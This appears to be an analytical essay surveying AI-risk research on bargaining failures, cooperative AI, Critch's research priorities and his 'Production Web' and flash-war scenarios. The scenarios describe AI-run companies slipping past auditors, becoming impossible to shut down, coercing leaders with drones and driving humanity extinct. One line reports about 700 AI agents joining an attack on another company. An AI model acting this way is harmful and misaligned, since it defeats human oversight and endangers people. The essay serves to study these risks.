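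### Why capable systems might fail to strike a bargain

AI systems with better models of each other could still come into conflict. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) asked how powerful AI systems could end up in wars, extortion or other interactions that destroy a great deal of value. Much of the agenda concerns systems that act as agents, but Clifton thought the same failures could occur among people using narrow AI tools like those Drexler described.

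Many of these failures are social dilemmas, in which everybody is better off if everybody cooperates but each player may have a reason to defect. Clifton's formal definition uses four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other player gets S. In a social dilemma, R is greater than P and S, and 2R is greater than T + S. There must also be some greed (T − R is positive) or some fear (P − S is positive). These are Clifton's three examples:

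| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The usual example of a prisoner's dilemma is an arms race, in which each side would most like to be the only one armed and would least like to be the only one unarmed. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a stag hunt, two hunters need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Reassurance may be enough to get the hunters to cooperate, because neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. It is not enough in the other two games, where a player does gain by doing so.

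Real opponents can also negotiate. War is costly, so in principle there should be a settlement that both sides prefer. Clifton took from the political scientist James Fearon three explanations for why rational opponents might still fight. The opponents may be unable to divide what they are fighting over or to commit to a settlement, or they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

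Clifton thought indivisible stakes were the least plausible of the three, and used an example from Robert Powell to explain why. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B on average. If both trust a war simulator, they can let a single run of it decide who gets the whole territory. This is worth 70 to A and 30 to B on average, since each avoids the loss from fighting.

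But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word, while a war would still be worth 20 to it on average. The simulator therefore prevents a war only if B can commit beforehand to accepting the result.

Binding promises matter even when the stakes are easy to divide. A comment under the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda described a state that expects to lose power relative to its rival. In the example above, suppose B will have an 80% chance of winning a war by next year. The two countries could agree today that A gets 65 and B gets 35, which both prefer to war. But next year a war would be worth 70 to B and 10 to A, so B could demand a new division. If B cannot make a binding promise not to do so, A may attack now, even though both sides know the odds.

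Private information can cause a war without any shift in power. Suppose B has secretly built a missile defence and now rates its chance of winning at 60%, while A still rates its own at 70%. A expects 60 from a war and B expects 50. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both sides what they expect from fighting. B could show A the defence, but A might then find a way around it. B could announce the defence without showing it, but A would have little reason to believe B, because B would gain from making the same announcement even if the defence did not exist.

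Clifton expected AI to change the conditions for bargaining. Systems might be able to inspect one another's workings, which would make promises easier to check, as in the program equilibria that ARCHES discussed. They might also modify themselves, or build successors, so that they had to keep a commitment. But they could commit to threats in the same way. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve or crash, so each has a reason to do it first. AI systems could similarly race to commit to threats, with disastrous results if two did so at once. Clifton was unsure whether transparency would help. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but being watched also gives the rival more reason to commit to a threat.

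On this view, a world with one dominant AI-enabled actor is attractive because conflict is less likely once that actor achieves dominance. Clifton thought such a world preferable at first sight, but warned that research on the balance of power between states suggests a less simple answer. Critch had rejected the same outcome because the whole world would depend on a single point of failure. Someone who takes bargaining failures seriously could therefore conclude either that one winner would be safer than many or that it would not.

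### Four abilities that cooperation needs

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a broader field of research. Dafoe worked at Oxford and his seven co-authors at DeepMind. The paper called the relation between a person and that person's AI system a "vertical" coordination problem, in which the person's wishes take priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, in which several parties have wishes that count. The field takes their preferences as given and studies how they could all do better. The vertical and horizontal problems correspond roughly to what ARCHES called single/single and multi/multi delegation.

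Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had concentrated too much on games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and there is no room for cooperation. The field's best-known successes with several players were in games of this kind, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Yet in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games that give two players two choices each, the players have some interests in common. To measure the imbalance, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers roughly by keyword and looked at what each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

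"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) divided the abilities needed for cooperation into four kinds. One of these, understanding, means taking proper account of the consequences of actions and of what others will do, including the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. Suppose one researcher cares only about having a collaborator, while the other strongly prefers a particular problem. If the first knows this, both will choose that problem, but otherwise they may end up working apart.

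Communication is the explicit sharing of information, such as what a player intends to do. It requires some common ground, since the recipient must understand the terms of the message. In a stag hunt, a hunter who announces that he will hunt the stag has every reason to do so if the other hunter believes him, so talk can be enough to secure cooperation. In chicken, talk may not be enough, because when one driver announces that he will go straight, the other can pretend not to have heard.

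Commitment is the ability to make credible promises or threats. Some commitments are unconditional, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, and others depend on what others do. Institutions are the shared beliefs, norms and rules that shape how people and organisations interact. They range from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions.

### Two obedient systems and one aquifer

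The prisoner's dilemma shows why obedient systems may still need the last two abilities. Suppose two farms draw water from the same aquifer, and each has an AI system that controls its pumps and tries to earn its owner as much as possible. The payoffs below come from Dafoe and colleagues, with one point worth $100,000 a season.

| | Farm B limits pumping | Farm B pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Farm A limits pumping** | A earns $100,000; B earns $100,000 | A loses $50,000; B earns $150,000 |
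| **Farm A pumps freely** | A earns $150,000; B loses $50,000 | A earns $0; B earns $0 |

Whether or not B limits its pumping, A's system leaves its owner $50,000 better off by pumping freely. B's system faces the same choice, so both pump freely and both owners earn nothing, when each could have earned $100,000 if both had limited their pumping. Neither system has misunderstood its owner or pursued a goal of its own, and making either one more obedient would not change the result.

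More understanding does not help either, because both systems already know the whole payoff table. They can talk, but a promise to limit pumping does not change the payoffs, so each would still do better by breaking it.

A commitment helps only if it is conditional. If A's system binds itself to limit pumping whatever happens, B's will pump freely and A's owner will lose $50,000. But suppose A's system binds itself to limit pumping if and only if B's does. B's system then has to choose between $100,000 and nothing, so it limits pumping and both owners get $100,000. This works only if B can verify the commitment and A's system can see what B's pumps are doing. A contract or tamper-proof hardware on the pumps could make this possible.

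An institution can instead change the payoffs. Suppose a water authority fines each farm $60,000 for pumping freely. A farm that pumps while the other holds back then ends up with $90,000, less than the $100,000 it would get by holding back too. If both pump, each loses $60,000 to the fine, and either could cut its loss to $50,000 by stopping. Any fine above $50,000 therefore makes holding back the better choice whatever the other farm does, provided the authority can detect free pumping and collect the money.

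Repetition may also be enough to keep both systems holding back. Suppose each system holds back until the other breaks the arrangement, and pumps freely from then on. Breaking it earns an extra $50,000 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another season is always more than one in three, holding back earns the owners more on average.

Better reasoning could make that arrangement less stable, so more capable AI systems will not necessarily cooperate better. If both systems know which season will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the season before either, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that players who cannot follow this reasoning all the way back may keep cooperating. They also cited experiments in which people sometimes contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly.

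Cooperation can also harm outsiders. If the farms were two shops, and they kept prices high instead of limiting pumping, the same conditional commitment would let them overcharge customers. Dafoe and colleagues cited research suggesting that pricing algorithms might make such collusion more likely, even without explicit communication between them. They also warned that advances in cooperation may make coercion easier, because a system that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated with one another, in a way that harmed another company.

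Dafoe and colleagues described cooperative AI as a bet that researchers from different disciplines would have something useful to tell each other. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### How Critch scored the research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten research areas scores out of ten on three criteria. The first was how much contributions to the area would help prevent risks as serious as human extinction. He tried to account for harmful uses and did not assume that only safety-minded people would use the results. The second was educational value, or how much a researcher who cared about those risks would learn from the area. The third was neglect, or how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary.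 He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made essentially no effort to defer to other researchers.

The table shows his scores, with his estimate of neglect in 2020 and his forecast for 2030. "Zero" means no human stakeholder is involved.

| Area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
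| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
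| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The three areas with several human stakeholders averaged 7 for helpfulness, those with one stakeholder averaged 4.75, and those with none averaged 2. Interpretability, the main exception, scored 8 partly because competing countries and companies may find it easier to reach agreements about AI systems whose reasoning they can inspect.

Critch judged research mainly by whether it would help society govern AI over the next 10 to 30 years. He expected people to make "governance demands", such as that AI be fair or not cause human extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they are one year away. Researchers who anticipate a demand and start publishing such methods therefore make it harder to dismiss.

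Preference learning, which trains systems to infer what people want, did badly on this test. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to build products people want and advertisements they click on. He thought they would fund this research anyway, and that progress would let them deploy powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for treaties. He extended this argument to AI alignment in general, which he considered valuable mostly for what researchers learn from it. He thought that using aligned AI to make the world safer directly amounted to taking over the world, and he did not want to encourage many people to try.

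Computational social choice studies how algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision, as voting systems do. Critch ranked it high because he expected that, if alignment succeeded, powerful AI that obeys its users would spread widely, in line with the multiplicity thesis in ARCHES. Society would then become too complex and fast for people to follow. Algorithms would have to help hold other algorithms to account, and somebody would have to decide which rules they enforce and whose interests those rules serve. He thought it would be a terrible idea to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people who had not studied them could not check the answers.

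Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what machine learning systems do. Critch compared AI companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need authorisation to develop synthetic viruses and must follow safety procedures and accept outside audits. In 2020 no comparable rules covered an AI company that built a dangerous algorithm in a private laboratory. He hoped that researchers who worried about opaque AI systems would start to worry about opaque companies. The area's low score for educational value reflects how little technical work existed.

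Critch's low score for multi-agent reinforcement learning is more surprising, because the field trains several AI systems to interact and was central to what Dafoe and colleagues had in mind. Critch thought it would most likely be used to help companies deploy fleets of fast machines. He made a partial exception for research that gets separately trained systems to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But it could also make machines so good at cooperating with one another that they gradually replace people. Critch and Dafoe and colleagues all thought interaction was neglected, but they disagreed about whether cooperation among machines was a safe place to start.

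### What the commenters disputed

Critch had given robustness to unfamiliar conditions a low score partly because he expected progress on it mostly to help companies deploy AI sooner. Christiano questioned this and suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to ten. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might release a product that scores six for reliability and four for speed, rather than four and six, and the public gets a safer product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treated it as nearly the only factor. On that view, a company releases its product at the same level of reliability as before, only sooner. But ARCHES remarks that society often learns from releasing technology too early, and if companies do release it too early,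 their standard of reliability is less fixed than Critch's reply implies.

Christiano also thought Critch had left out the most direct reason to work on alignment, which is that developers who can control what their AI systems are trying to do are less likely to build systems that competently do things nobody wants. Such systems could also help people negotiate agreements, which does not involve taking over the world. He argued that if one person can align one system, firms and governments can use the same methods, and systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that institutions needed to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

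Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up something destructive. The farms in the example above would be no better off with more capable pump controllers if they still had no way to hold each other to an agreement. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, with a structure that outsiders could inspect and recognise as fair. By then he thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. The argument over whether more researchers should therefore leave alignment continued through 2021.

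Rohin Shah accepted Critch's test but objected to how he had applied it. Shah argued that most governance demands will be vague, such as a demand that AI be fair. To meet one, developers have to work out which behaviour satisfies it, give the system a training signal that rewards that behaviour, and make sure the behaviour continues in unfamiliar conditions. The second step draws on much of the research that Critch had filed under preference learning, and the third is robustness. Critch had scored both areas 1. Another commenter, Nisan, added that an AI system may need to be well aligned with individuals before it can help two people draw up a contract under rules written by a third. Both points suggest that Critch's low scores are more appropriate for a product that guesses what shoppers like than for the methods that product depends on.

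Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that regulators needed new technical research before they could oversee AI. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process was not good enough. They could require the same documentation from developers of powerful AI without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. This weakens the case for pursuing those areas to make regulation possible, though auditors might still learn more from a system whose reasoning they can inspect.

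Daniel Filan objected that Critch seemed to treat demands for governance as good by default. Established companies can capture a regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors, and some rules come from people who know little about what they regulate. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for establishing a public say in how companies use data. Filan answered that EU regulators are not the same as the people of Europe. Critch defended the law as a first step that governments could improve, but agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

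Vanessa Kosoy tried to identify what the disagreement depended on by separating "atomic" alignment, of one system with one user, from "social" alignment, of all AI systems with society as a whole. She argued that if neither keeps up with AI's capabilities, the future will contain almost nothing that people value. If only atomic alignment keeps up, a small group may gain absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. Which kind deserves more work depends on how fast each would progress anyway, how hard each is, whether social alignment has to wait for atomic alignment, and how bad rule by a small group would be for everyone else. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should come first, and asked for more detailed arguments. Critch replied with his March 2021 post, which described how a world of many AI systems could drive humanity extinct.

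## Structural risk and Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch's March 2021 post developed an idea from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They argued that a technology can lead to disaster by changing the pressures on people, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it, and called this a structural perspective on risk. Critch wanted to know what keeps such pressures going. He described robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps, and told several stories in which such a process drives humanity extinct.

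### Accidents, misuse and structure

In early 2019, writers on AI risk usually divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, such as making a fake video to disrupt politics. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this division useful but thought it focused attention on the last step before the harm. Policymakers who think this way tend to propose ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders, and may miss earlier causes.

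Their main historical example was the railways of 1914. Armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War, even though the railways worked as designed. Many think the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

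Someone who studies misuse asks what would have happened if a malicious person had lacked the motive or the technology. Someone who studies accidents asks what a more careful engineer would have done. For the structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

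AI could add to the structural pressures that lead to conflict. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's submarines and missiles, the second might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could lead to war even if neither country used AI weapons. In cyber operations, rivals already have reasons to break into each other's networks before a crisis, and they would have more if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned economic effects, such as monopolies that form because AI favours big companies.

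Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

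Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such incentives by applying the same rules to every company, provided regulators have enough money and expertise. No comparable authority governs countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. If every government follows that policy, one government's mistaken belief about a rival could be enough to make the others start building these weapons.

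The structural category therefore adds possible remedies as well as causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted AI policy work, which already included engineers and ethicists, to include historians and social scientists too, because many of them study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them. They also wanted countries to start work on shared norms. For a norm to hold, countries have to agree on the problem and on what counts as a violation, be able to detect violations, and have the political means to punish them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was one of their examples of rivals managing this, at least for a time.

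The category's boundaries are unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) noted that "structural" could be reserved for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that this would make the category vague. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and it also involved people who deliberately disabled a brake. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that calling a product failure an accident still leaves room for blame, as with Boeing and its 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If the label does suggest that, a company might welcome it. The three perspectives are more useful for asking different questions about the same event than for classifying events, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented the structural perspective as a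 complement to the other two.

### What makes a process robust and agent-agnostic

Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to what makes dangerous processes persist. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he introduced the RAAP with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route for the group, and different people may be at the front at different times.

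A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A family business might recover from every setback as long as its founder is in charge, which makes it robust but not agent-agnostic. A crowd watching a street performer is agent-agnostic because it does not depend on any particular spectator, but it is not robust if rain may break it up for good.

Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and a commenter agreed. In everyday language, something robust is hard to change, while something resilient recovers after a change. The walkers are easy to distract, so their recovery is what matters.

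Critch argued that a process which recovers like this probably has a control loop, something that detects or responds to deviations and corrects them. A thermostat does this for room temperature. Among the walkers, someone who notices they have fallen behind speeds up. Critch thought competition plays this role in an economy. Companies that produce more quickly and cheaply earn more and expand, while slower ones lose business, so the economy keeps moving towards faster production even if nobody has chosen that goal.

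In Critch's account, mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. A mechanism is a set of rules for how people or organisations interact, such as an auction. A field, a term he took from sociology, is roughly a social arena where the surrounding conditions explain people's behaviour better than their freedom or chance does.

Suppose a city awards its cleaning contract each year to the lowest bidder. That rule is the mechanism. It creates a field in which every contractor watches the others' prices and expects to lose the contract if its own costs rise. The process is the gradual replacement of cleaners by machines, which continues no matter which contractor buys the first machine. A contractor persuaded to keep its staff would probably lose the contract. The city could have more effect by changing how it scores the bids.

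Critch called the prevention of dangerous RAAPs a problem of mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it. He pointed out that if you want to keep one member of a group from walking to a restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Similarly, he suspected that changing the structure of society might be easier than aligning or shutting down AI companies one at a time. The analogy is strained, because a few friends can easily agree on a new restaurant, whereas rival companies and governments have to reach an agreement and then enforce it.

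Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch with the concept, clarified in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the particular firms do. An analyst should therefore ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Gilbert thought multipolar failure would most likely come from particular kinds of market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

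### The Production Web

Critch's main story describes an economy that gradually stops needing people. Scott Alexander had imagined something similar in *Ascended Economy*, and ARCHES had included a shorter version among its social conditions for disaster, but Critch describes the steps in more detail.

The story starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, even resolving conflicts, and some firms automate the chief executive's job too. Firms that don't automate their management begin to fall behind.

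The most automated companies make deals faster than the others and increasingly trade among themselves. They include firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any outside company. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous payments.

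Each company now behaves roughly as though it were trying to maximise production in its industry. Its actual objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers trained during the early boom in management software. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and government auditors lose the records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts do little, because American-style antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

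Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and necessary for people's basic needs, so people can't shut them down. The companies no longer need to appease anyone and do less and less that benefits humans. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

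Critch then changed some of the details to show that the order of events and the identity of the actors need not matter.

| Version | What differs | Why oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software takes over management before engineering. | Companies stop using banks, and auditors lose track of their spending. |
| 1b | Software takes over engineering before management. | The same happens as in 1a. |
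| 1c | Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers. Governments demand detailed reports. | Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. |
| 1d | Self-running organisations that trade in a new digital currency take over much of the economy in about a year. | Governments respond slowly because the organisations seem to benefit nearly everyone. |

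Version 1c partly fills a gap in ARCHES, which had not explained why people who lost their economic leverage would also lose the power to stop the machines. In 1c, some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments don't, because they find it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The fast version, 1d, begins with a fictional company that wants people to use its currency, GasCoin. It releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build organisations that find business deals, arrange them by email and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Most soon work out that better bargaining software would earn them more, so they buy computing power to develop it. Around day 90, some start anonymous news sites and leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing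 to deal with the organisations. By day 150, the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company.

During the rest of the first year, one organisation hires about 100,000 carpenters to work with robots building free houses. They complete 10,000 houses a day, which rises to 100,000 after robots replace the carpenters. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive cars and yachts. Early in the second year, an organisation gets every nuclear power to disarm, after armed drones visit some of the leaders. Then three organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If every factory lasted at least ten days, one would become about 60 million in that time, though the shortage of land and materials would presumably slow this down.

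In all four versions, faster companies replace slower ones, people benefit enough to put off objecting, and governments fall behind before anyone understands the danger. But Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement does not show that a real economy would end up in the same place. He held that it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. Whether they would is one of the main points a sceptic would dispute, and he offered no version in which a government keeps up and the same outcome follows anyway. He also left the companies' objectives opaque in all four, which led Christiano and Kosoy to question whether the stories needed anything beyond ordinary misalignment.

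The fast version also has more in common with the older picture of scheming agents than the other three do. An organisation that plants news stories to weaken its trading partners, or sends drones to a head of state, is following a plan. Critch accepted that a single agent could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thought this more likely with many competitors, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. Yet the three factory-building organisations in his story avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, so they can apparently strike the kind of bargain that people in the story can't.

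### Flash wars

Critch applied the same method to war. Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous drones, in the hope of deterring an attack. In version 1a, each system automatically launches an all-out retaliation if it perceives an attack. One country's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, a team in each country watches the system's output, under public instructions to retaliate in the same way if they perceive an attack. A system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, which also leads to a war that kills everyone.

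Both versions involve deterring a major threat with another major threat. Critch agreed that the war would also be an accident, and that more reliable detection systems would help. But a malfunction leads to war only because the countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. He noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this a structural risk.

The choice between machines and people could still matter a lot, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a false alarm that looks like an attack. With automatic retaliation, the chance of war over 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Halving the rate of false alarms reduces it to about 26%. With the original detectors but human officers who recognise nine out of ten false alarms, it is about 6%. Both changes together reduce it to about 3%.

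So the war is agent-agnostic only if the officers follow their instructions. If they sometimes hesitate, replacing them with software greatly changes the risk, even though the background threat stays the same. A hotline that exposed nine out of ten false alarms before either side fired would reduce the risk as much as the sceptical officers do. This supports Critch's advice to work on reliability and structure together, but it weakens the suggestion that it makes little difference who carries out a step.

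Critch thought slower wars might be less likely to cause extinction because people would have more chances to make peace. But he thought a slow war could still cause it, for example if both sides in a world war reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to hunt each other's citizens and leaders. One commenter similarly said that the slow Production Web story requires people to miss opportunities to coordinate over a long period, while a sudden disaster requires much less bad luck or foolishness.

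### Two explanations and their remedies

Critch said there would be two ways to explain the Production Web if it came about. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, and that each played a significant part but none was mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competition to produce more led to processes that first removed people from control and then drove them extinct. He compared the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other.

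Someone who prefers the agent-focused explanation would try to give every agent a strong preference against marginalising or killing humans, while someone who prefers the agent-agnostic one would try to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch considered both kinds of intervention valuable, complementary and arguably necessary. He left open how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

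A standard model of selection, which Critch did not use, shows the difference between the remedies. Suppose fully automated companies account for a share *s* of production, and their annual growth rate exceeds that of human-run companies by *g*. Then ds/dt = g·s(1 − s). If *g* is 0.5, or 50 percentage points a year with continuous compounding, automated companies that start with 1% of production reach half of it in about nine years.

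Now suppose that when the automated companies reach half, a court closes enough of them to cut their share to 25%. If *g* stays at 0.5, they are back at half in just over two years, because the closures didn't remove the reason for their growth. In the model, an intervention that changes *g*, such as a new tax or safety rule, has a lasting effect. If it reduces *g* to zero, the automated share stays where it is, and if it makes *g* negative, the share falls.

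The agent-focused remedy can fail in the same way. Suppose some automated companies protect farmland and water, and this slows their growth by five percentage points a year compared with automated rivals that don't. Starting from equal shares, the careful companies fall to about 27% of the combined total after 20 years and about 8% after 50. A rule that slows every company equally by requiring the same protections removes this disadvantage. But a government can write such a rule only if it knows what a careful company does, and companies can follow it only if engineers can build systems that comply.

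Critch also stressed that not all RAAPs are bad. He endorsed a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation, where organisations compete to provide solutions to AI risks. The aim is for regulation to keep up with a technology that many companies develop at once. If that worked, safety would not depend on any one regulator being competent. But the market would need good rules, since AI companies could otherwise choose the most lenient regulator.

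### Whether "competitive pressure" explains anything

Evidence for a RAAP would have to come from disturbing the process or finding cases where something else disturbed it. For example, four of five delivery companies with equal market shares might let software manage their staff while the fifth refuses. If the fifth loses nearly all its customers to the others over ten years, the process looks robust. It looks much less robust if the fifth keeps its share and two of the others bring their managers back. Researchers can rarely arrange such an experiment, but bankruptcies, strikes and court rulings sometimes remove a company from a market for unrelated reasons.

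Any finding of this kind would apply only to the disturbance that researchers had studied, so calling a process robust means little without saying what it is robust against. The group walking to the restaurant would keep going if one person got distracted, but might not if they heard that the kitchen was on fire. Similarly, an industry that keeps automating after one company withdraws might stop if every large country banned the practice.

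Critch's explanation also risks being circular. If the only sign of competitive pressure is that companies automated, saying that pressure made them automate just restates that they did. To avoid this, someone would have to measure the pressure separately, for example by estimating how much profit a company loses by keeping human managers, or by checking whether industries that the law protects from competition automate more slowly. The Uber case provides some such evidence, because investigators learned why the engineers had switched off the brake. But it concerns only one decision, and some of the pressure came from inside the company.

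Competition can also make products safer. Critch cited policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top as well as to the bottom. Airlines might compete to seem safest if passengers avoid those that crash, while makers of business software might compete on speed if customers can't tell which product is safer. Knowing that companies face competitive pressure isn't enough to predict which will happen. An analyst also has to know what customers can observe and what earns a company more business.

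One commenter asked for a study of a single RAAP that covered its causes, the empirical evidence that it exists, and its effect on different threat models, or routes to catastrophe. To study automated management this way, researchers would first have to choose an outcome to measure, such as the share of a company's large decisions that no person reviews. They would then need to follow several industries in which different firms had automated first, since a process that always depends on the same firm is not agent-agnostic. They would also need to look for industries where the process stalled and test other explanations, such as executives copying each other or the software being better at the job. Critch did not attempt any of this. He had decided to describe the problems before proposing solutions, but a detailed description of one process would have made the problem easier to judge.

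The same commenter suggested that several such processes could operate together. For example, the drift towards easily measured goals that Christiano had described could combine with pressure to compete in production. Reducing either might then help, even if nobody had identified a single true cause.

Another commenter thought AI was not essential to the story, since human organisations with chainsaws, bulldozers and supertankers might destroy the environment in the same way, though more slowly. This objection follows fairly from calling the process agent-agnostic, and it raises the question of why centuries of commercial competition have not already pushed people out of the economy. A plausible answer is that companies have always needed human workers. Automation could remove that need, and so change where competition leads even if the pressure stayed the same. The process may work regardless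 of which company or AI system carries out each step, but it requires machines that can carry out all of them.

### Do companies always choose the most efficient option?

LessWrong readers later ranked Critch's post 20th in the forum's annual review of older writing, two places behind the story that Christiano published the month after it (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*). According to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi wrote in a review that the post was one of the most important ever written on its subject. Shimi had told everyone he mentored in alignment research to study it. He valued it for showing that a catastrophe does not require an agent that takes over the world. He thought Drexler had reached this insight earlier, but that Drexler's report was so unreadable that no one cared.

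When somebody asked which parts were imperfect, Shimi said that Critch assumes, in almost all the stories, that a significant part of the economy can and does make whatever change is most efficient. He argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

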